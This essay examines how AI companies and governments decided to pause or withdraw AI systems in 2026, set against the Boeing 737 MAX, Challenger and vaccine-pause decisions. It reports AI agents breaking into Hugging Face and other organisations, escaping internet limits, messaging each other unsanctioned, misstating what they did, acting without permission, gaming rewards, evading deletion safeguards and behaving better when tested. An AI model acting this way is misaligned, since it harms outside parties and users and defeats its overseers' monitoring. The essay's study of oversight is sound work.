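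The timing also fits their account. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, date the first escapes within OpenAI to May and the attacks on other companies to July. According to Singal, OpenAI did not notice the July attack until Hugging Face told it. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, according to a New York Times report quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

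Governments may not act until there is a more serious incident. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wants a pause or a sharp slowdown within a year, and advises campaigners to press the AI companies and the state of California for one. He recommends lobbying the federal government only if an incident occurs that is roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

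## What developers and governments have done when AI systems misbehaved

AI companies and governments have stopped enough AI systems that both cases can be checked against what people did. The examples range from a Microsoft chatbot in 2016 to a training run that Anthropic postponed in November 2026. The details matter because a company can announce a pause and keep selling everything it sold before.

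### Early stops

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and users soon got it to post racist messages. Meta put Galactica online in November 2022 as a tool for scientists, who found that it wrote convincing but false scientific text. Within days of each release, Microsoft took Tay offline and Meta took down Galactica's public demonstration, though researchers could still download Galactica's weights. The companies lost little by this, since neither was earning money from its model and the publicity was getting worse.

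California's suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis was far more expensive. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The department accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology and said officials had not at first seen footage of the dragging. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars in other states too. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

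The department could act because Cruise needed its permission to operate. A woman had also been injured and the department had a video of the accident, so nobody had to estimate the chance of future harm.

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people had been using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both countries restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards, and Grok kept running in most of the world.

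### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI could have stopped the July break-in at Hugging Face much sooner than it did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own dates:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, staff opened a security investigation. They repaired the service and resumed the hacking tests.
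- By 11 July, agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI led staff to begin stopping the tests.
- On 20 July, staff linked the agents to the break-in, and OpenAI announced this the next day.

OpenAI took eight days to begin stopping its agents. It took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to realise that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says it then notified Hugging Face, which contradicts Singal's statement that OpenAI noticed the attack only because Hugging Face told it.

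The best chance to prevent the break-in came on 5 July. OpenAI would have lost very little by leaving the hacking tests off for longer, but the leaders handling the problem did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signs. It already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. It believes the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

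There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI kept the tests running to protect revenue. But a decision-maker who has only half the evidence will underestimate p, as will one who explains the findings away.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quarantined the weights of the internal research model behind most of the attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI also described pausing any research use of its frontier models that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then let projects resume one at a time. In the same post, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, for the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI published its account of the break-in.

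Another reason, besides the break-in, was early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI said the new security measures had caused great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued.

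The products included GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on this model had copied some of Hugging Face's private data during the break-in, though the internal model did most of the damage. OpenAI points out that the models in the tests lacked the safeguards in its customers' versions. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack other computer systems.

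That is a legitimate reason to keep selling a model. An owner who would withdraw a model at a 1% chance of serious harm should withdraw one with a 5% chance, but not if safeguards cut that chance to 0.05%. However, OpenAI was judging its own safeguards with a test it had designed, and it stood to lose sales if it withdrew the model.

### Pausing a single model

OpenAI also paused an internal model that had taken actions its users did not want during long tasks. Before restoring staff access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor.

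The new monitor can pause a session while the model is working. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the user can then review what happened and decide whether the model should continue. A pause interrupts one task for a few minutes, so it is much less disruptive to the company than losing the whole model. But the user is also waiting for the work, and may be inclined to let the model continue.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

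OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, dates the incident to 20 September. An automatic stop failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert.

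OpenAI said the failure had caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. In August, it had tried to settle such questions with a rule for the most serious alerts. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If the September alert was one of these, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

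OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. This pause was broader than the one in August. The work resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to an OpenAI statement reported by The Tribune. That count starts on the day of the incident, and OpenAI decided on the wider pause afterwards, so the wider pause was probably a little shorter.

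OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting training. The pause therefore removed some of the risk, though outsiders can't easily tell how much. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

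OpenAI said it would not resume training the model from the 20 September incident, even though the training had already been penalising the behaviour correctly. Abandoning an unfinished model wastes the computing power used to train it, but customers do not notice.

OpenAI gave up more when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was finished and due for release in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), saying the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools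 when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI found these faults in its own tests before the model reached the public, so this is a good example of the early detection that Shah expected. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by responding to them. The earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports. Customers waited about seven weeks longer for an upgrade.

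### The order against Claude Fable 5

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June is the only case in 2026 in which a government made a leading American developer withdraw its best model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order because it had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let them identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one.

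Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not stop its researchers from looking for the weakness, or the finding from reaching the government.

Anthropic obeyed but objected strongly. In a statement that day, it said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the exploit.

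If Anthropic is right, the order was a false alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The order ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the order still affects users. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

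The disruption could have been much worse. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but those users had had access for only three days and could go back to Anthropic's other models. Few businesses can have come to depend on Fable 5 in that time.

### Anthropic's own stops

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had got into the real systems of three outside organisations. A contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's staff had not noticed at the time, so they never had to decide whether to stop.

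Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, the company also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the post, but some environments still awaited human review or better monitoring.

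Anthropic had interrupted its work earlier in the year without a public incident forcing it to. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview, a model that had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing most new features. This last step probably delayed features that customers would have paid for.

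In the same post, Anthropic admits that its automatic checks sometimes correctly flagged a flawed training environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false positive and the environment stayed in use. This is a small version of the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which each warning has an innocent explanation. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

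The most recent stops did not follow an incident. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that it had limited its own staff's use of one model.

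Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for only 11 days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A critic points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that index funds had to buy the shares that afternoon, so some of the rise may have had nothing to do with safety. He also notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so its newest products were already on sale.

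### How the stops compare

The table lists 13 stops. It leaves out Anthropic's February and April measures, which changed how training worked but did not stop a model for any length of time.

| System | What prompted the stop | Who decided | What stopped | What kept running | How long it lasted and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Racist posts | Microsoft | The chatbot | Microsoft's other products | Permanent |
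| Galactica (2022) | False scientific text | Meta | The public demonstration | Downloaded copies | Permanent |
| Cruise (2023) | A car dragged a pedestrian | California | Driverless cars in the state | Cars with a safety driver | Driverless taxis never returned |
| Grok (January 2026) | Sexualised images | Indonesia and Malaysia | Access in those countries | Grok in most other countries | Weeks, until the company promised safeguards |
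| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | A way past the safeguards | US Commerce Department | Both models, for all users | Anthropic's other models | 18 days, until Anthropic had a new filter |
| OpenAI's internal model (2026) | Unwanted actions on long tasks | OpenAI | Use by staff | Other models | Until new monitoring was ready |
| OpenAI's tests and research runs (July 2026) | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Hacking tests and research use of risky tools | Customer products | Gradual return under tighter security |
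| OpenAI's reinforcement learning (summer 2026) | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI | Training of models meant for release | Smaller runs and customer products | Two weeks, while OpenAI improved security |
| Anthropic's tests and training (summer 2026) | Break-ins by Claude | Anthropic | Hacking tests and riskier training | Products and other training | Several weeks for most, until new monitoring was ready |
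| OpenAI's most capable models (September 2026) | An agent got around internet limits | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal tool use | Customer products | 11 days, until OpenAI had tested and repaired its systems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Dishonesty and overreach in tests | OpenAI | A planned release | GPT-6 Astra | Permanent, but a successor followed in seven weeks |
| Anthropic's next model (November 2026) | A higher safety standard | Anthropic | The start of pretraining | Products already on sale | At least six weeks |
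| Anthropic's new frontier models (November 2026) | Safety measures needed to catch up | Anthropic | General release | Products already on sale | Still in force on 30 November |

Only three of the 13 stops withdrew something that was already earning money: Cruise's taxis, Grok and Anthropic's two models. Governments ordered all three, while the companies made the other ten decisions themselves. Counting Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 would add a fourth government order.

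Companies sometimes restrict a product that is already on sale. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people for about six months in 2024, after it produced historically inaccurate ones. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and restored the previous version. In both cases the rest of the product stayed available. Cruise went further and halted its cars outside California, but a regulator had already suspended them in California, its main market.

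Companies may leave their products running because they stop a system only when they lose little by doing so, as the stopping rule predicts for a decider who bears little of the possible harm. The danger may also have been greater in the laboratory, where the newest models were running with fewer safeguards. Both explanations probably contribute. Separating them would require a case in which a developer believed that a profitable product was dangerous even with its safeguards on, and no such case is publicly known.

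Four of the stops were permanent: Tay, Galactica, Cruise and GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also abandoned two unfinished models, the one that led the Hugging Face attack and the one from 20 September, but resumed work on others. Of all these, only Cruise had been a substantial business. Companies also retire paid models permanently, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but normally have a newer one to sell instead.

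When a company stopped something itself, it also decided when to start again. In the Fable 5 case, the government had to agree to a restart, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to improve its safeguards quickly, even though it thought the order was mistaken.

### Decisions that outsiders never hear about

The table cannot show how often people chose not to stop. A company that pauses training may tell the public, but one that sees a worrying result and carries on has no reason to announce it. Ten stops would be half of all cases if companies had considered stopping 20 times, but only 1% if they had considered it 1,000 times.

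There have been more incidents than stops. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. One pause can deal with many incidents, and staff discovered some of them long afterwards, so this doesn't mean OpenAI decided more than 100 times to carry on. Still, the figure means that a few well-known cases are a poor guide to how often something goes wrong.

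Companies may also stay silent about the incidents themselves. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during tests in May 2026, and Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. For about four months, nobody outside Google could have asked whether it should stop anything.

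Some stops also go unnoticed, which makes companies look less cautious than they are. Anthropic listed its pretraining delay among its business risks in a document for investors on 26 October, but the delay made headlines only after Amodei's essay five weeks later. The writer at Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know the pause had happened, since no outsider had seen the original November date or could check when training began. He still believes something was postponed, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

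In November, Exame summarised an Axios investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees thought certain unreleased models might never reach the public because they were more capable and harder to control. The companies were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones, and neither had announced a general halt. If they decide to continue, the public may not find out what evidence they had.

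Amodei has proposed letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". They could count how often staff considered stopping a system and decided against it, and publish the number if the company allowed it.

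## How much evidence of danger it takes to stop

A company that sees a worrying result and keeps its system running may think the result is too weak to act on. Warning signs sometimes appear in harmless systems and sometimes fail to appear in dangerous ones. Anyone who wants fewer false alarms has to accept more missed dangers, and the only way to avoid missing any is to stop every system. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) states that "the only absolutely safe aircraft is one that is out of service", so aviation regulators have the same problem.

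### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose companies are running 1,000 AI systems, and each dangerous one will do serious harm unless its owner stops it. The owners could act on a mild warning sign, such as a model disobeying an instruction during a test. This sign appears in 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. Or they could wait for a severe sign, such as a model disabling the software that monitors it, which appears in 50% of dangerous systems and 1% of safe ones.

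| Dangerous systems | Sign the owners act on | Correct alarms | False alarms | Dangers missed | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | Mild | 9 | 99 | 1 | 8% |
| 10 in 1,000 | Severe | 5 | 10 | 5 | 34% |
| 100 in 1,000 | Mild | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 in 1,000 | Severe | 50 | 9 | 50 | 85% |

When dangerous systems are rare, even a fairly accurate sign produces mostly false alarms. In the first row, 11 out of 12 alarms are false. An owner with a stopping threshold of 5% should still act on each alarm, because the chance that the system is dangerous is about 8%. Owners who wait for the severe sign order 93 fewer stops than those who act on the mild one, but they miss four more dangerous systems. Acting on the mild sign is therefore better if a disaster is more than about 23 times as bad as a stop.

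An owner who has ordered several needless stops will find the next alarm easier to ignore, and partly with good reason. Suppose a new warning sign seems equally likely to be good, with one alarm in three correct, or nearly worthless, with one in 100 correct. The first alarm then has a 17% chance of being correct. After five false alarms in a row, the next has only a 4.9% chance, so an owner who stops the system only when that chance is at least 5% should no longer respond. But a good sign's first five alarms will all be false 13% of the time, so some owners will end up ignoring a sign that works.

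Some of the earlier alarms may have been correct. If engineers repair a system during a pause and nothing goes wrong afterwards, nobody can be sure the system would have done harm, and critics can call the pause a waste of money. Staff who have dismissed many alarms may also become careless. Anthropic's reviewers, for example, dismissed some correct flags about flawed training environments.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

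In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down, and Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. Just over a week later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond to such a failure.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, FAA staff estimated in December that there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing never fixed the software, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying.

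Fifteen crashes sounds like an overwhelming case for grounding the aircraft, but the estimate covered 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and airlines had only 387 of the aircraft by the following March. The precise forecast was 15.4 crashes, as The Columbian reports. If the risk per aircraft stayed constant, that implies about a 2.4% chance of another crash in the seven months before the fix:

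**15.4 × (387 × 7/12) / (4,800 × 30) = 0.024**

Good Morning America puts the fleet's life at about 45 years, which would lower the chance to 1.6%. Officials might have found either figure tolerable for a few months, but the House Transportation Committee did not, and it accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with the public's safety. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft in the five months after the crash.

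The estimate was probably far too low. It assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly if MCAS failed. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose a real aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. If one pilot in ten would have responded wrongly, the chance of another crash before the fix was about one in five.

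The one-in-100 figure was an estimate, not a measurement. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he had used the same figure in a different assessment after several pilots gave him very different guesses. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". HSToday reported that the US Transportation Department's inspector general later concluded that the FAA had broadly followed its process but lacked data on how pilots react in emergencies.

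In February 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, described the crash to members of Congress as a "one-off" and blamed the pilots.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The Independent reports that engineers in the FAA's Seattle office thought the two crashes looked similar and recommended grounding the aircraft. On 12 March one engineer estimated in a draft analysis that the risk was more than 13 times the agency's guideline. Shepardson reports that an official took this to mean a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. The daily risk was now about 40 times what the December estimate had implied.

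But some data suggested that the two crashes had different causes, and Wallace quotes the inspector general's finding that senior officials "waited for more detailed data to arrive". Nobody finished the draft or sent it to managers for review. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon. The accident caused no serious injuries, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*, but the FAA says it grounded the model within hours. Nobody could blame the pilots for the blowout, and officials would have remembered the criticism after 2019. They could also expect a fairly short grounding, because inspectors could check and clear each of the 171 aircraft.

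### Challenger and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F.

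The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes testimony from the people who argued about whether to launch. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch, but that he would not go against it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, could not put a number on the danger. His best evidence was a cold launch a year earlier, when a lot of soot had got past a seal, but soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F.

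Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves. A senior manager asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat", and Lund dropped his objection. He later testified, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

Before a normal launch, engineers had to show that the shuttle was safe. That evening, Lund and Boisjoly felt they had to show it was unsafe. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. If the evidence points to a 10% chance of disaster, for example, nobody can prove that the launch is safe or that it will fail, so the launch goes ahead only if the burden is on the people who object.

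NASA could have waited for a warmer day, but a short delay could have turned into a long one, because accepting the engineers' temperature limit for one flight would have made it hard to ignore on later ones. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, apparently said that the agency would not be able to launch until April.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA came to fly with damaged seals through a process she called the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found unexpected damage, studied it, decided that it was acceptable, and then judged the next flight by this lower standard. On her account, people could follow the rules throughout and never knowingly gamble with anyone's life.

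The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault in the shuttle's booster joints, then failed to fix it and finally accepted it as a risk of flying. From July 1985, NASA had a formal constraint against launching with the problem unresolved, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed its booster project, waived it for six flights in a row. Even Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who opposed the Challenger launch, had been comfortable with flying at normal temperatures.

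Each safe flight made the damage look more acceptable, but safe flights are weak evidence against a rare disaster. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. A fault that destroys one flight in 25, on average, would still leave the first 24 unharmed 38% of the time:

**(24/25)²⁴ = 38%**

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, thought Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to managers' power over their engineers. The conversation about Lund's two hats supports Perrow's view. Normalization also can't explain why NASA's most senior officials approved the launch. They had never heard of the constraint or the waivers, so they couldn't have gotten used to them. The Commission thought these officials would probably have refused to launch if they had known all the facts.

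Hindsight is another problem for the theory. Organisations often accept an odd result because it really is harmless, and people are unlikely to call this "normalization of deviance" unless a disaster follows.

### Six blood clots in 6.8 million doses

On 13 April 2021 two US health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration, recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine. They had reports of six cases of a rare and severe kind of blood clot after more than 6.8 million doses, or about 0.9 cases per million doses. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, said the agencies were acting "out of an abundance of caution" while they reviewed the cases.

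The true risk may have been higher than it looked. Symptoms had started 6 to 13 days after the injection, so some recent recipients might not have fallen ill yet. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, which suggests the risk to younger women was well above the average.

Even so, at the reported rate, holding back a million doses would have prevented only about one of these clots. If a million people had gone without any vaccine for two weeks, Covid might easily have done more harm than that. But Americans could get the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines instead. The agencies also wanted doctors to know that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients, so the pause could save lives even if it prevented no clots.

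### Why the decisions differed

The table compares the decisions. The third column shows what the people in charge seem to have wanted someone to prove.

| Decision | Evidence | Proof wanted | Substitute | Victims so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 737 MAX flying (2018) | One crash and a forecast of 15 more | That it was unsafe | Other aircraft, at a high cost to airlines | Everyone on the Lion Air flight |
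| Launch Challenger (1986) | Damage to seals, worse after a cold launch | That it was unsafe | A launch on a warmer day | None |
| Pause the vaccine (2021) | Six clots | That it was safe | Two other vaccines | Six patients |
| Ground the 737-9 MAX (2024) | A hole in one aircraft | That it was safe | Other aircraft, at a high cost to airlines | Nobody with serious injuries |

Whether victims were identifiable explains these decisions least well. People often care more about a named person than about a number in a forecast, and the six patients may have made the vaccine's risk feel more real. But the FAA did not ground the aircraft after the Lion Air crash, whose victims were also identifiable, and it did ground the 737-9 MAX after an accident that seriously injured nobody.

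The vaccine was easy to pause partly because two others were available. But having an alternative isn't always enough to make people stop, since NASA launched in cold weather when it could have waited for a warmer day.

The burden of proof fits all four decisions, but it may partly reflect what people already wanted to do. Officials who are reluctant to stop something can always ask for more data. It also matters whether an innocent explanation is available. The FAA could blame the Lion Air pilots, and NASA could point to the soot from a warm launch. A rare combination of clots and low platelet counts in six recently vaccinated women was harder to explain away.

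Four famous cases can't establish which factor matters most. Two of them are famous because they ended in disaster, and nobody holds an inquiry into similar decisions that end safely, such as a shuttle launch in cold weather with no accident.

### What an AI incident proves

AI developers have differed on who should bear the burden of proof. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts puts it on whoever wants to keep going. When Anthropic complained in June that the government had offered only verbal evidence against Fable 5, it put the burden on whoever wanted to stop.

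People can nearly always find an innocent explanation for an AI incident, because they can blame the test. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reviews criticisms of experiments on scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what a system's developers or users want. Some tests are too simple to resemble real use, or encourage the model to play an evil AI. Others show that a model can scheme when researchers prompt it to, but not that it tends to. Researchers have sometimes collected striking anecdotes instead of testing a hypothesis, and experiments can't show how common scheming is in everyday use.

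These criticisms are reasons to think that p is lower than the experiments suggest. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a problem that could mean that p is higher. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so a good result doesn't prove that the model is safe.

To avoid relying on artificial tests, researchers looked for incidents among ordinary users. They analysed more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems, posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 incidents related to scheming. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but some did damage. For example, coding agents got around safeguards meant to stop them deleting files, and users lost important work.

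These incidents happened in real use, not in a contrived experiment. But not all 698 were schemes, because the researchers also counted models that were only disobedient or only secretive. People are also more likely to post a conversation if something strange happens in it. The rise in incidents doesn't show that models were becoming more inclined to misbehave. If people were giving AI agents five times as much work by March, the number of incidents per task would hardly have changed.

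A transcript shows what a model did and wrote, but often not why. An agent that deletes a protected file may have misunderstood the instruction, or understood it and worked around it. Heidy Khlaaf and the news outlets that wrote of models having "gone rogue" had a similar disagreement about the Hugging Face break-in.

The owner of a dangerous system doesn't have to settle whether it has intentions before stopping it. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, had no intentions, and it still made the plane too dangerous to fly. The decision to stop a system should depend on how likely it is to do more harm.

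The system's intent matters more when the owner is deciding whether to switch it back on. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a harmful act was an ordinary error and a 10% chance that the model was scheming. Engineers make a repair and test the model again. The model passes 95% of the time if the problem was an error, and 90% of the time if it is scheming, because it recognises the test. A pass lowers the chance of scheming only from 10% to 9.5%, so the owner has learned almost nothing about whether the model is scheming.

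Developers can check some innocent explanations instead of assuming them. If a strange prompt caused the bad behaviour, for instance, the behaviour should disappear when they remove the prompt. That result is less convincing if the model can tell it is still being tested.

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that companies dismissing an incident because the model was too incompetent to succeed are safe only until their models become more capable than the companies are prepared for. Although a failed escape attempt is reassuring about the model's abilities, it is still a worrying sign of what the model might try. Developers are working to increase those abilities, so the reassurance may not last long.

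Good evidence can also arrive too late. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that reports can take months to reach public databases of AI incidents, and that the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious one. An emergency response might need the information within hours. They add that nobody monitors real-world scheming across all AI models, so outsiders depend on the developers for information. The FAA similarly depended on Boeing in 2018, and didn't know about the simulator test when it estimated how pilots would react.

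## What stopping costs those who depend on the system

An owner who accepts that a system is dangerous may still keep it running because too many people rely on it. In the stopping rule, this reliance raises C, the cost of stopping.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the ways people could lose control of an AI system. The paper uses a method from safety-critical industries in which analysts treat the people in charge as a controller keeping a process within safe limits. They then ask how the controller could go wrong, for example by not acting, acting too late or ending a safety measure too soon.

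In one scenario, the people in charge recognise that they need to take a system offline but are unwilling to. A company may need the revenue, or an essential service may run on the system. Powerful investors may resist a shutdown, and managers who have staked their reputations on a project may be slow to admit that it has gone wrong. In another scenario, organisations relax their safeguards after a quiet period that was due to luck.

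The study is a conceptual analysis, and its worked example is an imaginary surveillance system. It has no data on how often any of this happens. But nuclear regulators, a post office and the US government have all had to decide whether to stop something people relied on.

### How dependence forms

A company usually starts by running an AI system alongside its old way of working. Once the system seems reliable, the company stops paying for both. It cancels the old software and doesn't replace clerks who leave, which is sensible as long as the system keeps working. The remaining clerks get less practice, and new recruits never learn to do the job by hand.

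Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who each settle 10 claims a day. It hands most of the work to an AI system and keeps 20 clerks. If the developer withdraws the system, 800 claims a day go unsettled. The insurer can hire and train five clerks a week, so it needs 16 weeks before it can keep up with new claims, and by then about 32,000 claims have piled up. If it had kept 60 clerks, it would need eight weeks, and the backlog would be about 8,000. Halving the number of missing clerks cuts the backlog by three quarters because the daily shortfall is smaller and ends sooner. The first clerks a company keeps therefore reduce C the most.

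Other businesses also build on the system. A software firm may sell the insurer a product that sends every document to another company's model, and the insurer may not know which one. If each of its ten suppliers has an independent 20% chance of relying on a particular model, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. An official considering a shutdown order would struggle to add up the losses from this indirect reliance in advance.

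People can hand over work and still keep control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system and institutions able to change the arrangement. The danger is that these disappear unnoticed. Barrett and his co-authors recommend regular audits to catch safety controls that have slowly decayed. A company could similarly audit its dependence by working without the system for a day every few months. It would lose some output each time but find out whether its substitute still worked.

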